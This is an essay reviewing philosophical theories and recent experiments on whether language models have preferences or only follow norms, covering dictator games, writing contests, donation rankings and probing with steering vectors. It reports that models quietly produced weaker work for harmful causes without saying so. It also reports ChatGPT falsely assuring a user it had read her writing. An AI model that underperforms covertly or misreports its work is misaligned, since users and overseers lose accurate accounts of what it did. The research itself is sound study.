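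The generous player gives $50 in every row, and so would a program that could print only "50". An experimenter can distinguish them by multiplying the gift, as Dodivers and Rafai did. If each dollar given becomes four, the player's formula becomes √(100 − *g*) + √(4*g*), which is highest at *g* = 80, so the player would give $80 while the program would still print "50".

Researchers could check the guesses behind two of the columns. Krupka and Weber's raters could establish what people think is fair in each situation. A base model could provide the text column, because its training fits its probabilities to how texts continue.

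For an interpretationist, the difference between following a norm and caring about the stranger is real exactly when the two interpretations predict different offers and one predicts better. If a model gives nothing from earned money, $80 where custom requires it, and $50 in secret, then it wants to be fair, as far as these games can show. Where two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no fact about which is right. A footnote in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* makes the same point about similar attributions of beliefs. Davidson compared such cases to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where different numbers describe the same facts.

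However, a tie in five games does not establish a tie in general. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls for studying models' behaviour across the many kinds of context in which they work, and variants of one game cover very few of these. Interpretationists therefore care about what a model would do as well as what it has done, which brings their view close to the view that a desire is a disposition.

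### What ChatGPT wants

In a paper, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to the question of what ChatGPT wants. Goldstein calls their view "objective interpretationism" in a comment on the blog pauldfr, where he compares desires to tectonic plates. Geologists accept that the plates are real, not merely "as if" objects, because their best theory needs them to explain the evidence. On this view, a system likewise has beliefs and desires exactly when the best theory of its behaviour includes them. The view does not require the system to have structured internal representations.

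Goldstein also thinks that each conversation, rather than the whole model, is an agent with its own beliefs and desires. On this view, a conversation that begins with an instruction to be selfish and one that begins with an instruction to be generous may be two agents that want different things, although the same weights produce both. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* focuses instead on the Assistant character that the model simulates.

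If Goldstein is right, Wang and colleagues' hundred games with GPT-4o sampled a hundred agents once each. Pooling their answers is still reasonable, because agents that start from identical prompts should have the same tendencies. Llama 4 Scout is harder to interpret, because it gave 45 per cent as a player and recommended 1 per cent as an adviser. If the player and the adviser are different agents, neither is inconsistent. But an interpreter who assigns every conflict between conversations to different agents will never find a model irrational, so a stricter test is to present the different games within one conversation. Earlier answers would then influence later ones, so a steady pattern might only show that the model is repeating its earlier answers.

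David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, also ties the agent to the conversation, but he calls it a "quasi-agent" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that Chalmers borrows the interpretationist's definition without offering it as a theory of belief. A conversation has a quasi-desire for fairness if we can interpret its behaviour as that of someone who wants fairness. This leaves open whether the desire is genuine, so Goldstein and Chalmers could disagree about that even if they agreed on every offer in the table.

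### Whether interpretation comes too cheaply

People's writing mostly reflects their beliefs and desires, so a system that imitates it will seem to have some too. A recording of a generous man's diary also sounds generous, though the recording has no desires. Lederman and Mahowald recognize that interpretationism is permissive. It allows very simple creatures to have attitudes, and it doesn't require each attitude to correspond to something inside them.

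The usual reply is that a recording can't respond to a new situation. We can't use it to find out what the diarist would do if he had earned the money. A language model can be given any number of new games, and the interpretation has to predict the model's choices in them.

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine as a counterexample to this reply. It stores a sensible response to every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up the right one each time. It would pass any test of that length, yet it seems to want nothing. No actual language model works like this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, so a network has to exploit regularities. But Block's objection concerns what would follow if such a machine existed. Interpretationists must either accept that it would have desires or add a condition about how a system produces its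 behaviour, in which case behaviour alone no longer determines what a system wants.

An experiment that Freire and colleagues mention raises a similar difficulty. Viewers of a short film by the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel see geometric shapes moving and describe pursuit, fear and escape. A viewer may predict a triangle's next move by supposing that it is afraid. The prediction works because the film-makers moved the triangle as a frightened person would. A language model's apparent wants may likewise come from the people who wrote its training text. But the film-makers chose every movement in advance, whereas nobody chose what a model would do in a game it had never encountered.

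### Whether "it predicts text" does as well

It is not obvious how anyone would use the text interpretation to make a prediction, although it seems to make talk of desires unnecessary. Running the network gives the answer without any interpretation, as the Martians' physics does. Counting what followed the same words in the training text rarely works, because most long prompts have never occurred there. For example, no text describes this town, with its custom of giving $80 and a dictator who has earned the money.

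In practice, people predict how a text will continue by asking who is speaking and what that person wants. A reader expects "50" after "She gave him $" if the story has shown that the woman is fair, and "0" if it has shown that she is greedy. Interpretationists can therefore reply that only someone who already models the speaker's wants can use the text interpretation. On their view, it includes an interpretation in terms of desires and adds a claim about how the behaviour came about.

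"It writes what raters reward" describes an assistant more accurately than "it predicts text", but we have to know what raters want to predict what they reward.

This reply establishes less than it may seem to, because the wants that make a text predictable may belong only to a character in it. We can predict what Scrooge will do from his greed without supposing that Dickens, or the paper the story is printed on, is greedy. The text interpretation also predicts some behaviour that no attribution of desires does. For example, GPT-4o tends to answer "A" in close comparisons, whatever the options describe. By Dennett's own method, we should return to the design stance here, as we would with a chess program that has a bug.

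Many people wrote the training text, so a program that reproduced their choices in proportion would give half in some games and nothing in others. GPT-4o made a hundred identical offers at a temperature of one, which look more like the choices of a single steady player. This counts against the idea that it imitates the whole range of human players, though it could still be imitating one character.

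Describing the mechanism behind a model's output also does not rule out that the model acts for reasons. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, asks whether chatbots converse for reasons, as people do when they ask a question because they want to know the answer. He points out that neural mechanisms produce human speech too. So "the network computed a high probability for 50" and "it gave half because it wanted to be fair" can both be true.

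### Talk of desires as useful pretence

Someone can find the intentional stance useful and still deny that language models want anything. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, defends a similar view about meaning. Mallory argues that the leading theories of meaning imply that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because chatbots lack communicative intentions, do not follow conventions or lack the right causal links to the world. But Mallory also argues that people who talk to chatbots need not be confused, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which the outputs mean something.

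Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements into questions. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was alarmed when his secretary, who knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He called such reactions delusional. Mallory replies that the secretary could rationally imagine a listener while believing there was none.

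Make-believe can also convey facts. We can tell someone where Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot, although Italy is not a boot. "The model wants to be fair" might likewise be a convenient fiction that helps us predict its offers. Mallory's argument is about the meaning of outputs, but it extends fairly easily to desires.

The comparison with the boot also suggests how an interpretationist would answer. A map shows the shape of Italy without mentioning boots, so we lose nothing by dropping the pretence. If a fictionalist can describe a model's behaviour without mentioning wants, and the description is as short and predicts as well, then we can drop talk of wants too. If no such description exists, talk of wants describes a pattern that is real by Dennett's standard, and it is hard to see why it is a fiction.

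*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) rejects Mallory's starting point and argues that chatbots' outputs are meaningful even if chatbots have no mental states. In its main example, ChatGPT assured a user, Guinzburg, that it was assessing her writing when it had not retrieved the texts. Because the words had their ordinary meaning, the assurance was false. An interpreter should therefore treat a model's statement that it "wants to be fair" as behaviour to predict, not as testimony about its desires.

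Freire and colleagues are more sceptical about the stance itself. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, as people see faces in clouds, and find no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that users attribute to them. They caution that better conversation could simply make the illusion stronger. They describe the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is really like.

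That is a reasonable way to use the stance, but it is weaker than Dennett's own position, that being a believer is nothing more than being a system the strategy reliably predicts. Freire and colleagues assume there is something more when they demand independent evidence of "genuine" intentionality. Their warning is strongest where users rely on an impression of a mind without testing it, and weaker against an interpretation that has correctly predicted a model's offers in games nobody had tried before. A sceptic who rejects that interpretation too has to say what a real desire would add, either in the model's behaviour elsewhere or in the mechanism that produces it.

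## Preference as a disposition that carries over to other situations

Someone who wants a stranger to have $50 will give it to her in a dictator game. He will also work to earn it for her if he can, try another way to pay if the first fails, and check that the money arrived. Dispositional theories hold that his preference consists of such tendencies. A sceptic may ask what a real desire would add to a good prediction of a model's offers in the game. One answer from these theories is that the desire should also affect what the model does in other situations.

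### What the disposition includes

Salt is soluble even while it is dry, because it would dissolve in water. Dispositionalists similarly think of desires as facts about what someone would do. *AI Wellbeing*, by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. A man who posts a cheque to a stranger but gets her address wrong still wants her to have the money, because she would have received it if he had been right about where she lived.

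This is close to interpretationism, but it helps an experimenter decide what to look for. A person who prefers an outcome tends to choose it, try harder when effort makes it more likely, look for ways to achieve it, and persist when something gets in the way. Some philosophers add that desire directs people's attention to whatever is relevant to what they want.

*AI Wellbeing* calls a theory of desire narrow if it counts only tendencies to behave and to enter other mental states, and wide if it also counts tendencies to have conscious experiences. One wide theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If that is right and language models are not conscious, they have no desires, and no experiment on their behaviour could show otherwise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can imagine someone who acts from duty without pleasure,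 and that we could know what visiting aliens wanted while still wondering whether they were conscious. The first example, unlike the second, assumes that acting from duty is acting on a desire, which is part of the dispute about norms and preferences.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes all three kinds of tendency in his account of belief, and treats a being that has only some of them as a borderline case. The idea extends easily to preferences. A man may say he prefers opera to football and choose opera whenever a friend offers him both, yet never buy a ticket himself or mind when a performance is cancelled. It would be misleading to say either that he has the preference or that he lacks it. On this account, a language model without experiences could be at most a borderline case, but it could be closer to or further from a clear case.

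Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the narrow theories to language agents, which are programs that add a memory and a planning routine to a language model. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town where each agent begins with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. One agent's goals included planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. It chose steps toward its goal and adjusted them, as someone who wanted a party would.

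According to the narrow theories, then, the agent wanted the party. The experimenters had written the goal into its description, but for a dispositionalist the origin of a tendency does not matter. The example shows that a model can acquire a broad set of tendencies by being told what it wants. It does not show whether a model has such tendencies when nobody has told it what to want, which is what matters for the unprompted $50.

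### How a norm's tendencies differ

Following a norm is also a disposition, but it is tied to a kind of situation and, at least on Bicchieri's account, depends on what other people do and approve of. The table compares a player who wants the stranger to gain with one who follows a social norm of sharing windfalls and has no other interest in her.

| Situation | Wants the stranger to gain | Follows the sharing norm |
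|---|---|---|
| Dividing a windfall | Gives a share | Gives half |
| The payment fails | Tries another way | Tries another way |
| People no longer approve of sharing | Keeps giving | Stops giving |
| The stranger gets $50 if the player's essay wins a contest | Writes a better essay | Writes as usual |

A norm and a preference lead to different behaviour when the situation changes but the outcome stays the same. The essay contest shows this most clearly, because a norm about sharing windfalls does not cover how well to write. Persistence alone does not distinguish them, because a person who feels obliged to share will also find a way round a faulty payment machine.

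But other norms apply to writing. A professional may think she ought to do good work for any client, whatever the client does with the proceeds. If a player writes equally well for every prize, that is evidence against a preference among the prizes, but the experimenter still has to find out why the player writes as well as it does.

### Promising models what they rank highest

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a contest of this kind with seven assistants, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to each model's pairwise choices. The outcomes were political policies and saving various numbers of people of different religions or nationalities, or animals of different species. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fit with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and with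 at least 0.889 for every model and type of outcome. The models also almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer, so the preferences are good by the revealed-preference standard.

The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on the cause of a technical failure, and translations from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a contest in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in that outcome, with one from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. In DeepSeek V3.2's ranking of nationalities, for instance, saving 60 people from Kenya came first and saving one person from Russia came last.

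Three other language models judged the two entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They compared each pair in both orders and declared a tie for more than half of the 8,400 pairs. If the utilities worked as incentives, the entry written for the preferred outcome should have won a clear majority of the remaining comparisons, but it won only 51.2 per cent.

The same procedure measured the effect of other changes to the prompt:

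| Entry that might differ | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7 to 53.6 |
| Exhortation to try hard | No exhortation | 76.8% | 71.8 to 81.8 |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1 to 65.7 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7 to 45.3 |

Exhortation clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the "world-class" role did so in 10, and a high-utility outcome did so in none. For the harmful outcomes, Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. These outcomes made the work worse, even with outright refusals removed. The effect was largest for grant abstracts, where the entry with the harmful outcome won only 29.9 per cent of the time.

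### Why the controls matter

The 51.2 per cent would mean little without the other three comparisons, because the judges might have been unable to tell good work from bad, or the models might have ignored everything in the prompt except the task. The exhortation comparison rules out the first possibility. The harmful-outcome prompts make the second unlikely, because they also placed the outcome in the description of the contest.

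The controls also help with a subtler objection. Suppose effort *e* raises a player's chance of winning by *pe*, the prize is worth *v* to the player, and the effort costs *ke*²/2. The player's expected gain is

*pve* − *ke*²/2,

which is highest at *e* = *pv*/*k*. When effort is costly, a better prize brings more of it. But if effort costs almost nothing, *k* is close to zero, and the player will make the greatest possible effort for any prize with a positive value. Most of the low-utility outcomes were still good things, such as saving one person's life. A model that wanted both outcomes, and found writing no trouble, would therefore write equally well for both.

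But such a model would already be doing its best, so an exhortation could not improve its work. In the exhortation test, a win funded care at a children's hospital in both versions, yet the exhortation still produced much better entries. Prompts with high-utility outcomes did no better than the plain hospital prompt, winning 48.6 per cent of those comparisons. The models could therefore have done better when a highly ranked outcome was at stake, but did not.

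Zhou and Ackerman checked whether the differences in utility were too small to have an effect. The preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but its win rate did not rise steadily with the gap before that. The bottom of the policy rankings includes a national ban on abortion and the return of conscription, so a few low-utility outcomes may have had the same effect on models as the harmful ones. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

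### What the contest leaves open

The exhortation may have changed how the models interpreted the task. It made the failure reports about 66 words longer and the essays about 17 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer entries. A user who writes that an essay is extremely important is asking for something more elaborate than a user who just asks for an essay. A model could do its best at both requests, as it understands them, in which case a promised prize could not have improved the result.

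The models may also have disbelieved the promise, since few real sponsors pay to save exactly 60 people of one nationality because someone wrote a good essay. The results for harmful outcomes show only that the models took in what the prompt said, not that they believed it. A norm against helping a harmful cause can apply to a request even if the model doubts that anyone will carry out the harm. But a preference for saving lives gives a model a reason to write better only if it thinks lives depend on its writing. On Stalnaker's definition, a model that disbelieved the sponsor could fail this test and still have the desire to save lives.

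The experiment also did not include people. A professional translator might translate a passage equally well for 60 Kenyans and for one Russian, and we would not conclude that she had no preference between them. Human results would show how much difference to expect from a player who has the preference. All seven models had been through post-training, so the experiment cannot show whether the gap between ranking and effort was there in the base models or appeared later. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most capable systems because of the cost.

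Their conclusion that choices between pairs of outcomes are not evidence of an incentive is well supported for these tasks. They also suggest that the method is not finding desires at all, but that follows only if trying harder is essential to desire, and a theory that allows borderline cases does not make any single tendency essential.

### Advice, refusals and quiz answers

Other tendencies do follow models' rankings. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested five unnamed frontier models from two providers. They built a ranking of 72 possible donation recipients for each model by asking which it preferred from every pair. When they asked the models to rank 36 of the recipients directly, the two rankings correlated at 0.91 or 0.92.

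In separate conversations, a user asked which of two entities to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at between 0.94 and 0.98. This is a weak test of carry-over, because recommending one of two recipients is very similar to saying which one is preferable. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models to use their own rankings.

The refusals are more interesting because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the pair included entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. A norm could still explain this pattern. If the low-ranked entities were the controversial ones, a model with a norm of staying out of controversies would rank them low and also avoid recommending them.

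Slama and colleagues then asked the models yes-or-no questions about short passages. They told the models that the user was in a competition and that correct answers would win money for one of the 72 entities. Two models answered slightly more accurately for entities they preferred. For one of these, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. A third model tended to be more accurate for entities it preferred less, but this was statistically significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The remaining two models showed no relationship between preference and accuracy. On harder tasks that required web searches or breaking into computer systems, the researchers compared only the five most and five least preferred entities. They found no effect, but note that they had too little data on these tasks to detect a small one.

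In the quiz, Model C refused more often to answer when a low-ranked entity would benefit, and its responses in those cases were also more likely to describe helping as cheating. A rule against cheating applies whoever gets the money, so if Model C had been following that rule, its refusals should not have depended on the recipient. Slama and colleagues suggest that the entity was the real reason in such cases. This looks like a preference presented as a norm, although the evidence comes from an exploratory analysis in which another language model sorted the refusals by reason. The pattern is not general, since Model D refused more often for entities it preferred.

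These findings agree with those of the writing contest where the two overlap. Both show that models have stable rankings and that these rankings have little or no effect on how well the models perform. The quiz could detect much smaller effects because one set alone contained 9,427 questions. The contest could not have detected a difference of half a percentage point, though a difference that small would also indicate only a very faint desire.

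### Reported motivation

*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of a large set of tasks. The ratings were stable when the models were asked again. In separate sessions, models choosing between two tasks tended to pick the one they had rated higher. When a model picked the same task both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. Ratings also correlated with the quality of the work, as judged by a language model, at between 0.33 and 0.41.

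The prompt told models to select a task and then do it, but the experimenters stopped each run once the model had chosen, so no model had to do the task it chose. The correlation between ratings and answer quality is also hard to interpret, because it was measured across different tasks. Models gave low ratings to counting from one to a billion, which they can't complete, and high ratings to explaining code, which they do well. Ratings that only reflected how good the answer was likely to be would produce the same correlation. Zhou and Ackerman avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

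Nahum and colleagues also changed the framing of a task without changing the task itself. A promised reward of $1,000 raised the models' ratings of the task and made them more likely to choose it, but rewards and encouragement had mixed effects on the quality of the work. Framing the task as futile or meaningless reliably made the work worse. The futility message included the words "no point in trying hard", which is nearly an instruction not to try. Again, models responded more reliably to being told how hard to work than to being told what the work would bring.

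Some of the ratings seem to come from what people write about motivation. The models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. Human participants expected a typical person to be highly motivated to do this but a language model to be unmotivated. Across 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated with participants' expectations of both people (0.47) and language models (0.39). Text continuation would explain the first correlation well.

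### What carries over between games

Carrying over does not always mean doing the same thing. Take a player whose utility is

*U* = (1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*,

where *X* is the player's own money, *Y* is the other player's and *a* is the weight on the other. In a dictator game, each dollar given costs the player one dollar and benefits the other by one, so the player gives only if *a* is above 0.5. In a public goods game where each token contributed returns 0.4 to the contributor and pays the other player 0.8, contributing costs 0.6 and benefits the other by 0.8. The player contributes if 0.8*a* is greater than 0.6(1 − *a*), or when *a* is above about 0.43. Someone with a weight of 0.45 therefore keeps everything in the first game and contributes everything in the second. An observer who looked only for similar behaviour would wrongly call that player inconsistent.

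Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated a fuller version of this formula, with added weights for inequality and the environment. Their model also allowed for ways a player might fail to maximize its utility, such as planning only one round ahead, repeating its last move or choosing at random. They fitted the model to three open-weight systems playing a public goods game and two other games in which individual and group interests conflict. They also fitted the utility formula to the systems' answers on 15 economic choice tests, ten established and five they designed themselves.

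Preferences estimated from the choice tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. Some pattern therefore carries over between interactive games even when the choice tests do not detect it.

Calling that pattern the systems' own preference would be premature. Abels and colleagues gave the systems 24 different sets of priorities in the prompt, such as caring about one's own money or about everyone's equally, and also ran a condition with no such instruction. A system that receives the same priorities in every game should show some consistency just by following them. As with the Smallville agent, assigning priorities to a model produces tendencies that extend to new situations. The fitted model also includes habits of choice, such as repeating the last move, so part of what transfers may be habit.

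### Is this norm-following without outcome preferences?

In the writing contest, models responded to instructions, to the role they were given and to harmful causes, but not to outcomes they ranked highly. Many conscientious employees behave like this. A translator at an agency takes the same care whichever charity her client supports. She takes more care when the client says that the job matters, and works to a higher standard if the agency has presented her as its best translator. If the client turns out to be a fraudster, she makes less effort. We could explain all of this by the norms of her job, without mentioning any preference about what the clients achieve.

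The pattern is roughly what norm-following without outcome preferences would look like, but only if the right norm is chosen. Most people think one ought to take more care when lives depend on the work. A model guided by that norm would have written better when a win would save 1,000 people than when nothing was at stake, and the models showed no such difference. To fit the results, the norm has to be something like "do what the user asks, to the standard the user asks for", and choosing it after seeing the results is the mistake that Krupka and Weber's ratings were meant to prevent. The experiments also didn't vary what other people do or approve of. They are much stronger evidence that the models lack a preference than that they follow a norm.

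The cases with harmful outcomes are also ambiguous. A norm against assisting with harm would most naturally lead to an open refusal. A player that hands in a poor entry without saying so might instead want the harmful cause to lose, which would be a preference about an outcome. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could reverse the consequence, so that the sponsor will cancel a harmful project if the entry wins. A player that wants to prevent the harm should then write better than usual, while one that only avoids contributing to harm should write as usual. A network that produces worse text whenever the prompt mentions something harmful should still write worse.

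The whole pattern could also arise without norms or preferences. In post-training, an answer's reward depends on how well it meets the request. It probably never depended on whether a sponsor had promised to save anyone, so training probably didn't teach the network to link the quality of its writing to promised outcomes. Training did reward detecting what standard the user wanted and holding back from harmful projects. Pre-training may have contributed too, since a text introduced as the work of a world-class essayist is usually better than average. Running the contest on base models, with the prompt rewritten as the opening of a document, would show how much of the pattern exists before post-training.

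Slama and colleagues raise the possibility that models have preferences but that training for helpfulness keeps them from affecting the work. Philosophers would call this a masked disposition. A glass wrapped in foam, for example, is still fragile even though it won't break when dropped. Masking would explain why rankings influence advice and refusals, where being helpful does not dictate one answer, but hardly affect accuracy. The danger is that any missing effect can be explained away as masked. Researchers can test the claim if they can remove the mask, for example by comparing versions of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training, as Slama and colleagues propose. They also suggest that the rankings may be learned associations too shallow to drive behaviour, in which case removing the mask would reveal no hidden effect.

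For now, the most sensible theory of preference for these models is one that allows borderline cases. On such a theory, they have part of a preference, but less of one than fitted utilities suggest. They very consistently choose saving 60 Kenyans over saving one Russian, and related rankings guide the advice they give and some of their refusals. But they do not work harder for what they choose, and these studies did not test whether they would look for other ways to get it or persist despite obstacles.

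The $50 case has been tested even less in this way. An experimenter could give a model a windfall to divide with a stranger and then, in a separate conversation, tell the model that the same stranger will win $50 if it writes a good essay. If the model gave away half the windfall but made no extra effort on the essay, it would be sharing money without otherwise acting as though it wanted the stranger to have any.

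## Preference as an internal state with a causal role

Two models could make the same offers in every game through different processes. One might evaluate each division and choose the best, while the other applies a local custom without ranking the options. Functionalists think this difference matters because they define a mental state by its role in a system: what typically causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. On this view, a preference is a state that registers how good an option is and, together with beliefs, drives choice.

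### How a preference differs from a belief about approval

A standard formula from decision theory divides the work between beliefs and preferences:

value of an offer = Σ *P*(outcome | offer) × *V*(outcome).

Beliefs supply the probabilities *P*, and preferences supply the values *V*. Suppose a player wants the stranger to have $50, then learns that the payment machine transfers $10 less than the amount typed. The player's values stay the same, but its beliefs change, so it types 60.

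A belief about what people approve of belongs with the probabilities. The player can use it to predict which offers will meet with approval, but it affects the choice only if *V* gives approval some weight. A tourist may know that people in a town disapprove of eating in the street and eat there anyway, because he doesn't mind their disapproval. On this account, a norm-follower needs both a belief about the norm and a preference for complying with it.

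*Desire and Motivation*, an entry in the online philosophy index PhilPapers, distinguishes beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs function to match the world, while desires function to make the world match them. Many philosophers infer the Humean view that nobody acts without a desire. "Besire" theorists disagree and hold that some beliefs can motivate by themselves. If they are right, the judgement that one ought to share could produce the $50 without any preference for compliance.

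Other theories treat desire as closer to belief. *A puzzle for evaluation theories of desire* (Grzankowski, 2021) describes a view on which to desire something is to judge that it is good. This view has trouble explaining a smoker who craves a cigarette but thinks smoking it would be bad in every way. Even if the view is correct, judging that an outcome is good differs from judging that other people approve of it.

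*Pleasure and Desire*, an essay on a philosophy blog, models a state that registers "good to me". It treats pleasure and displeasure as representations of what is good or bad for an animal's survival and reproduction. These representations can be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that food contains sugar or fat. They influence choice and learning because they carry information about what benefits the animal.

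Under functionalism, which systems have preferences depends on how the causal role of a preference is specified. *AI Wellbeing* explains that psychofunctionalists take this role from the science of human cognition, which sets a demanding standard. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked for states that have meaning and cause behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents meet this condition easily, because the English sentences in their memory directly shape what they do. But an agent would store "I want the stranger to have $50" in the same way as "people here think one should share", and either sentence might lead it to give $50. If one is a desire and the other a belief, the difference must lie in how the network uses them.

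### Representing the world and acting on it

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against two requirements for having beliefs and desires: internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act.

For the first test, they draw five conditions from theories of representation. Internal states must carry information about the world, help cause behaviour, support something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a selection process such as evolution or training. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that reads a feature from a network's internal activity, to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Its error rate was 1.7 per cent. When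 the researchers edited the activity to encode a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed to match.

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models meet all five conditions, but note that the conditions come in degrees and that Othello-GPT may rely partly on thousands of small rules of thumb. They find the evidence about action inconclusive. Slight changes of wording can alter what a model does, users set the goals that AI agents pursue, and most agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. They suggest that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might underlie the apparent instability. A model with that goal would have a preference for the user's approval.

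Some researchers expect internal evidence to settle more than behaviour can about whether a model has preferences, because they have complete access to the network. But a model trained on Othello games could represent every square of the board correctly without ranking a win above a loss. For evidence of a preference, researchers would need to find an internal state that tracks how good an option is to the model, and show by experiment that this state affects what the model chooses.

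### A direction that tracks a model's choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for such a state, which they call an evaluative representation, in two open-weight assistants, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. For example, representing ice cream as good is evaluative, while representing it as cold is descriptive.

They began with 6,000 tasks, including real users' requests, competition mathematics problems and harmful requests. They showed the model two tasks at a time, had it choose one to complete, and fitted a utility to each task by the method of Mazeika and colleagues. They then gave the model each task alone and recorded its internal activity at the token that ends the user's message. A linear probe predicts the utility from that activity:

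*û* = *w* · *x* + *b*.

Here *x* is the activity, which in Gemma is a list of 5,376 numbers. *w* contains a weight for each number, and *b* is a constant. If the activity were only two numbers, 3 and 1, with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, the prediction would be 1.3 plus *b*. Gilg and colleagues call *w* the preference vector. They fitted it on 4,000 tasks and used another 1,000 to tune the procedure.

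On the remaining 1,000 tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. The utilities tended to be high for mathematics and low for harmful requests, so a probe could achieve these correlations just by recognizing topics. But when the researchers left one topic out of the fit and tested the probe on it, the correlations were still 0.834 and 0.872. A probe trained on a text encoder, a separate network that converts a text into numbers representing its content, predicted the utilities less well.

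Better evidence of evaluation comes from changing what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. When a prompt said "you adore cheese" or the reverse, both the model's choices of cheese-related tasks and the probe's scores changed. For tasks on subjects the prompts mentioned, the two changes correlated at about 0.95.

One test used a character called Damien Kross, whose prompt says that he enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, inserted replies that carried the requests out, and read the probe at the end of each reply. With no character, Gemma's average probe score was 4.52 lower for harmful tasks than for harmless ones. With the Kross prompt, it was 1.15 higher. The text encoder's gap narrowed from −3.23 to −1.01 but did not reverse. If the vector represented what society approves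 of, Gemma's gap should also have stayed negative, so the vector seems to track something that depends on the character.

This reversal occurred in only one model, at one position in the text. The gap shrank without changing sign in Qwen, and at the end of the user's message in both models. The text encoder's scores also reflect more than content, because an instruction to lie reversed them for true and false statements.

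### From reading the state to changing it

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Gilg and colleagues therefore steered Gemma by adding a multiple of the vector to its activity while it read one task and subtracting the same amount while it read the other. Adding *kw* changes a task's score by a predictable amount:

*w* · (*x* + *kw*) = *w* · *x* + *k*|*w*|².

At the strongest setting, about 6 per cent of the activity's normal size, the probability of choosing the steered task rose from about 0.01 to 0.99. The two figures largely reflect the same result, because steering one task up always meant steering the other down. Steering only one task had about half the effect, and when both tasks were harmless, nearly all of that effect came from making a task less attractive. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect.

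The same method failed on Qwen. In a small pilot, the largest shift at a similar strength was 0.06, and much stronger steering produced shifts of no more than 0.17. Qwen's probe predicted utilities better than Gemma's, so a probe's accuracy doesn't guarantee that steering with it will change choices. Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, may explain the failure. So far, there is evidence that Qwen represents what it will choose, but not that this representation drives the choice.

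Even in Gemma, the vector's normal role is uncertain. When the researchers removed its direction from the network's activity, 98 to 99 per cent of choices stayed the same. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving 75 to 96 per cent the same. Gilg and colleagues think the model spreads the computation of a choice across many directions. They also consider that one direction among 5,376 may be too small to matter, but the larger effect of removing random directions does not fit well with that explanation.

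Steering experiments show that an internal state can produce a choice, but a functionalist wants to know whether it ordinarily does. Desires also do more than drive choices. They motivate effort, for example, and models do not seem to work harder for the outcomes they rank highest. Finally, these experiments test which tasks a model will do, so they cannot show whether it wants a stranger to benefit.

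### Preference or compliance with the prompt

The persona prompt for Damien Kross states what he wants, so a harmful task is both what the character likes and what the prompt calls for. In an appendix, Gilg and colleagues ask whether the vector tracks compliance with the persona prompt instead of preference. Their question applies the distinction between norms and preferences to an internal state.

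They point out that steering can make a character act against its prompt. Kross chose whichever task the researchers steered upwards, including harmless ones. If the vector increased obedience, turning it up should have pushed Kross towards the harmful task, whichever task's tokens they steered.

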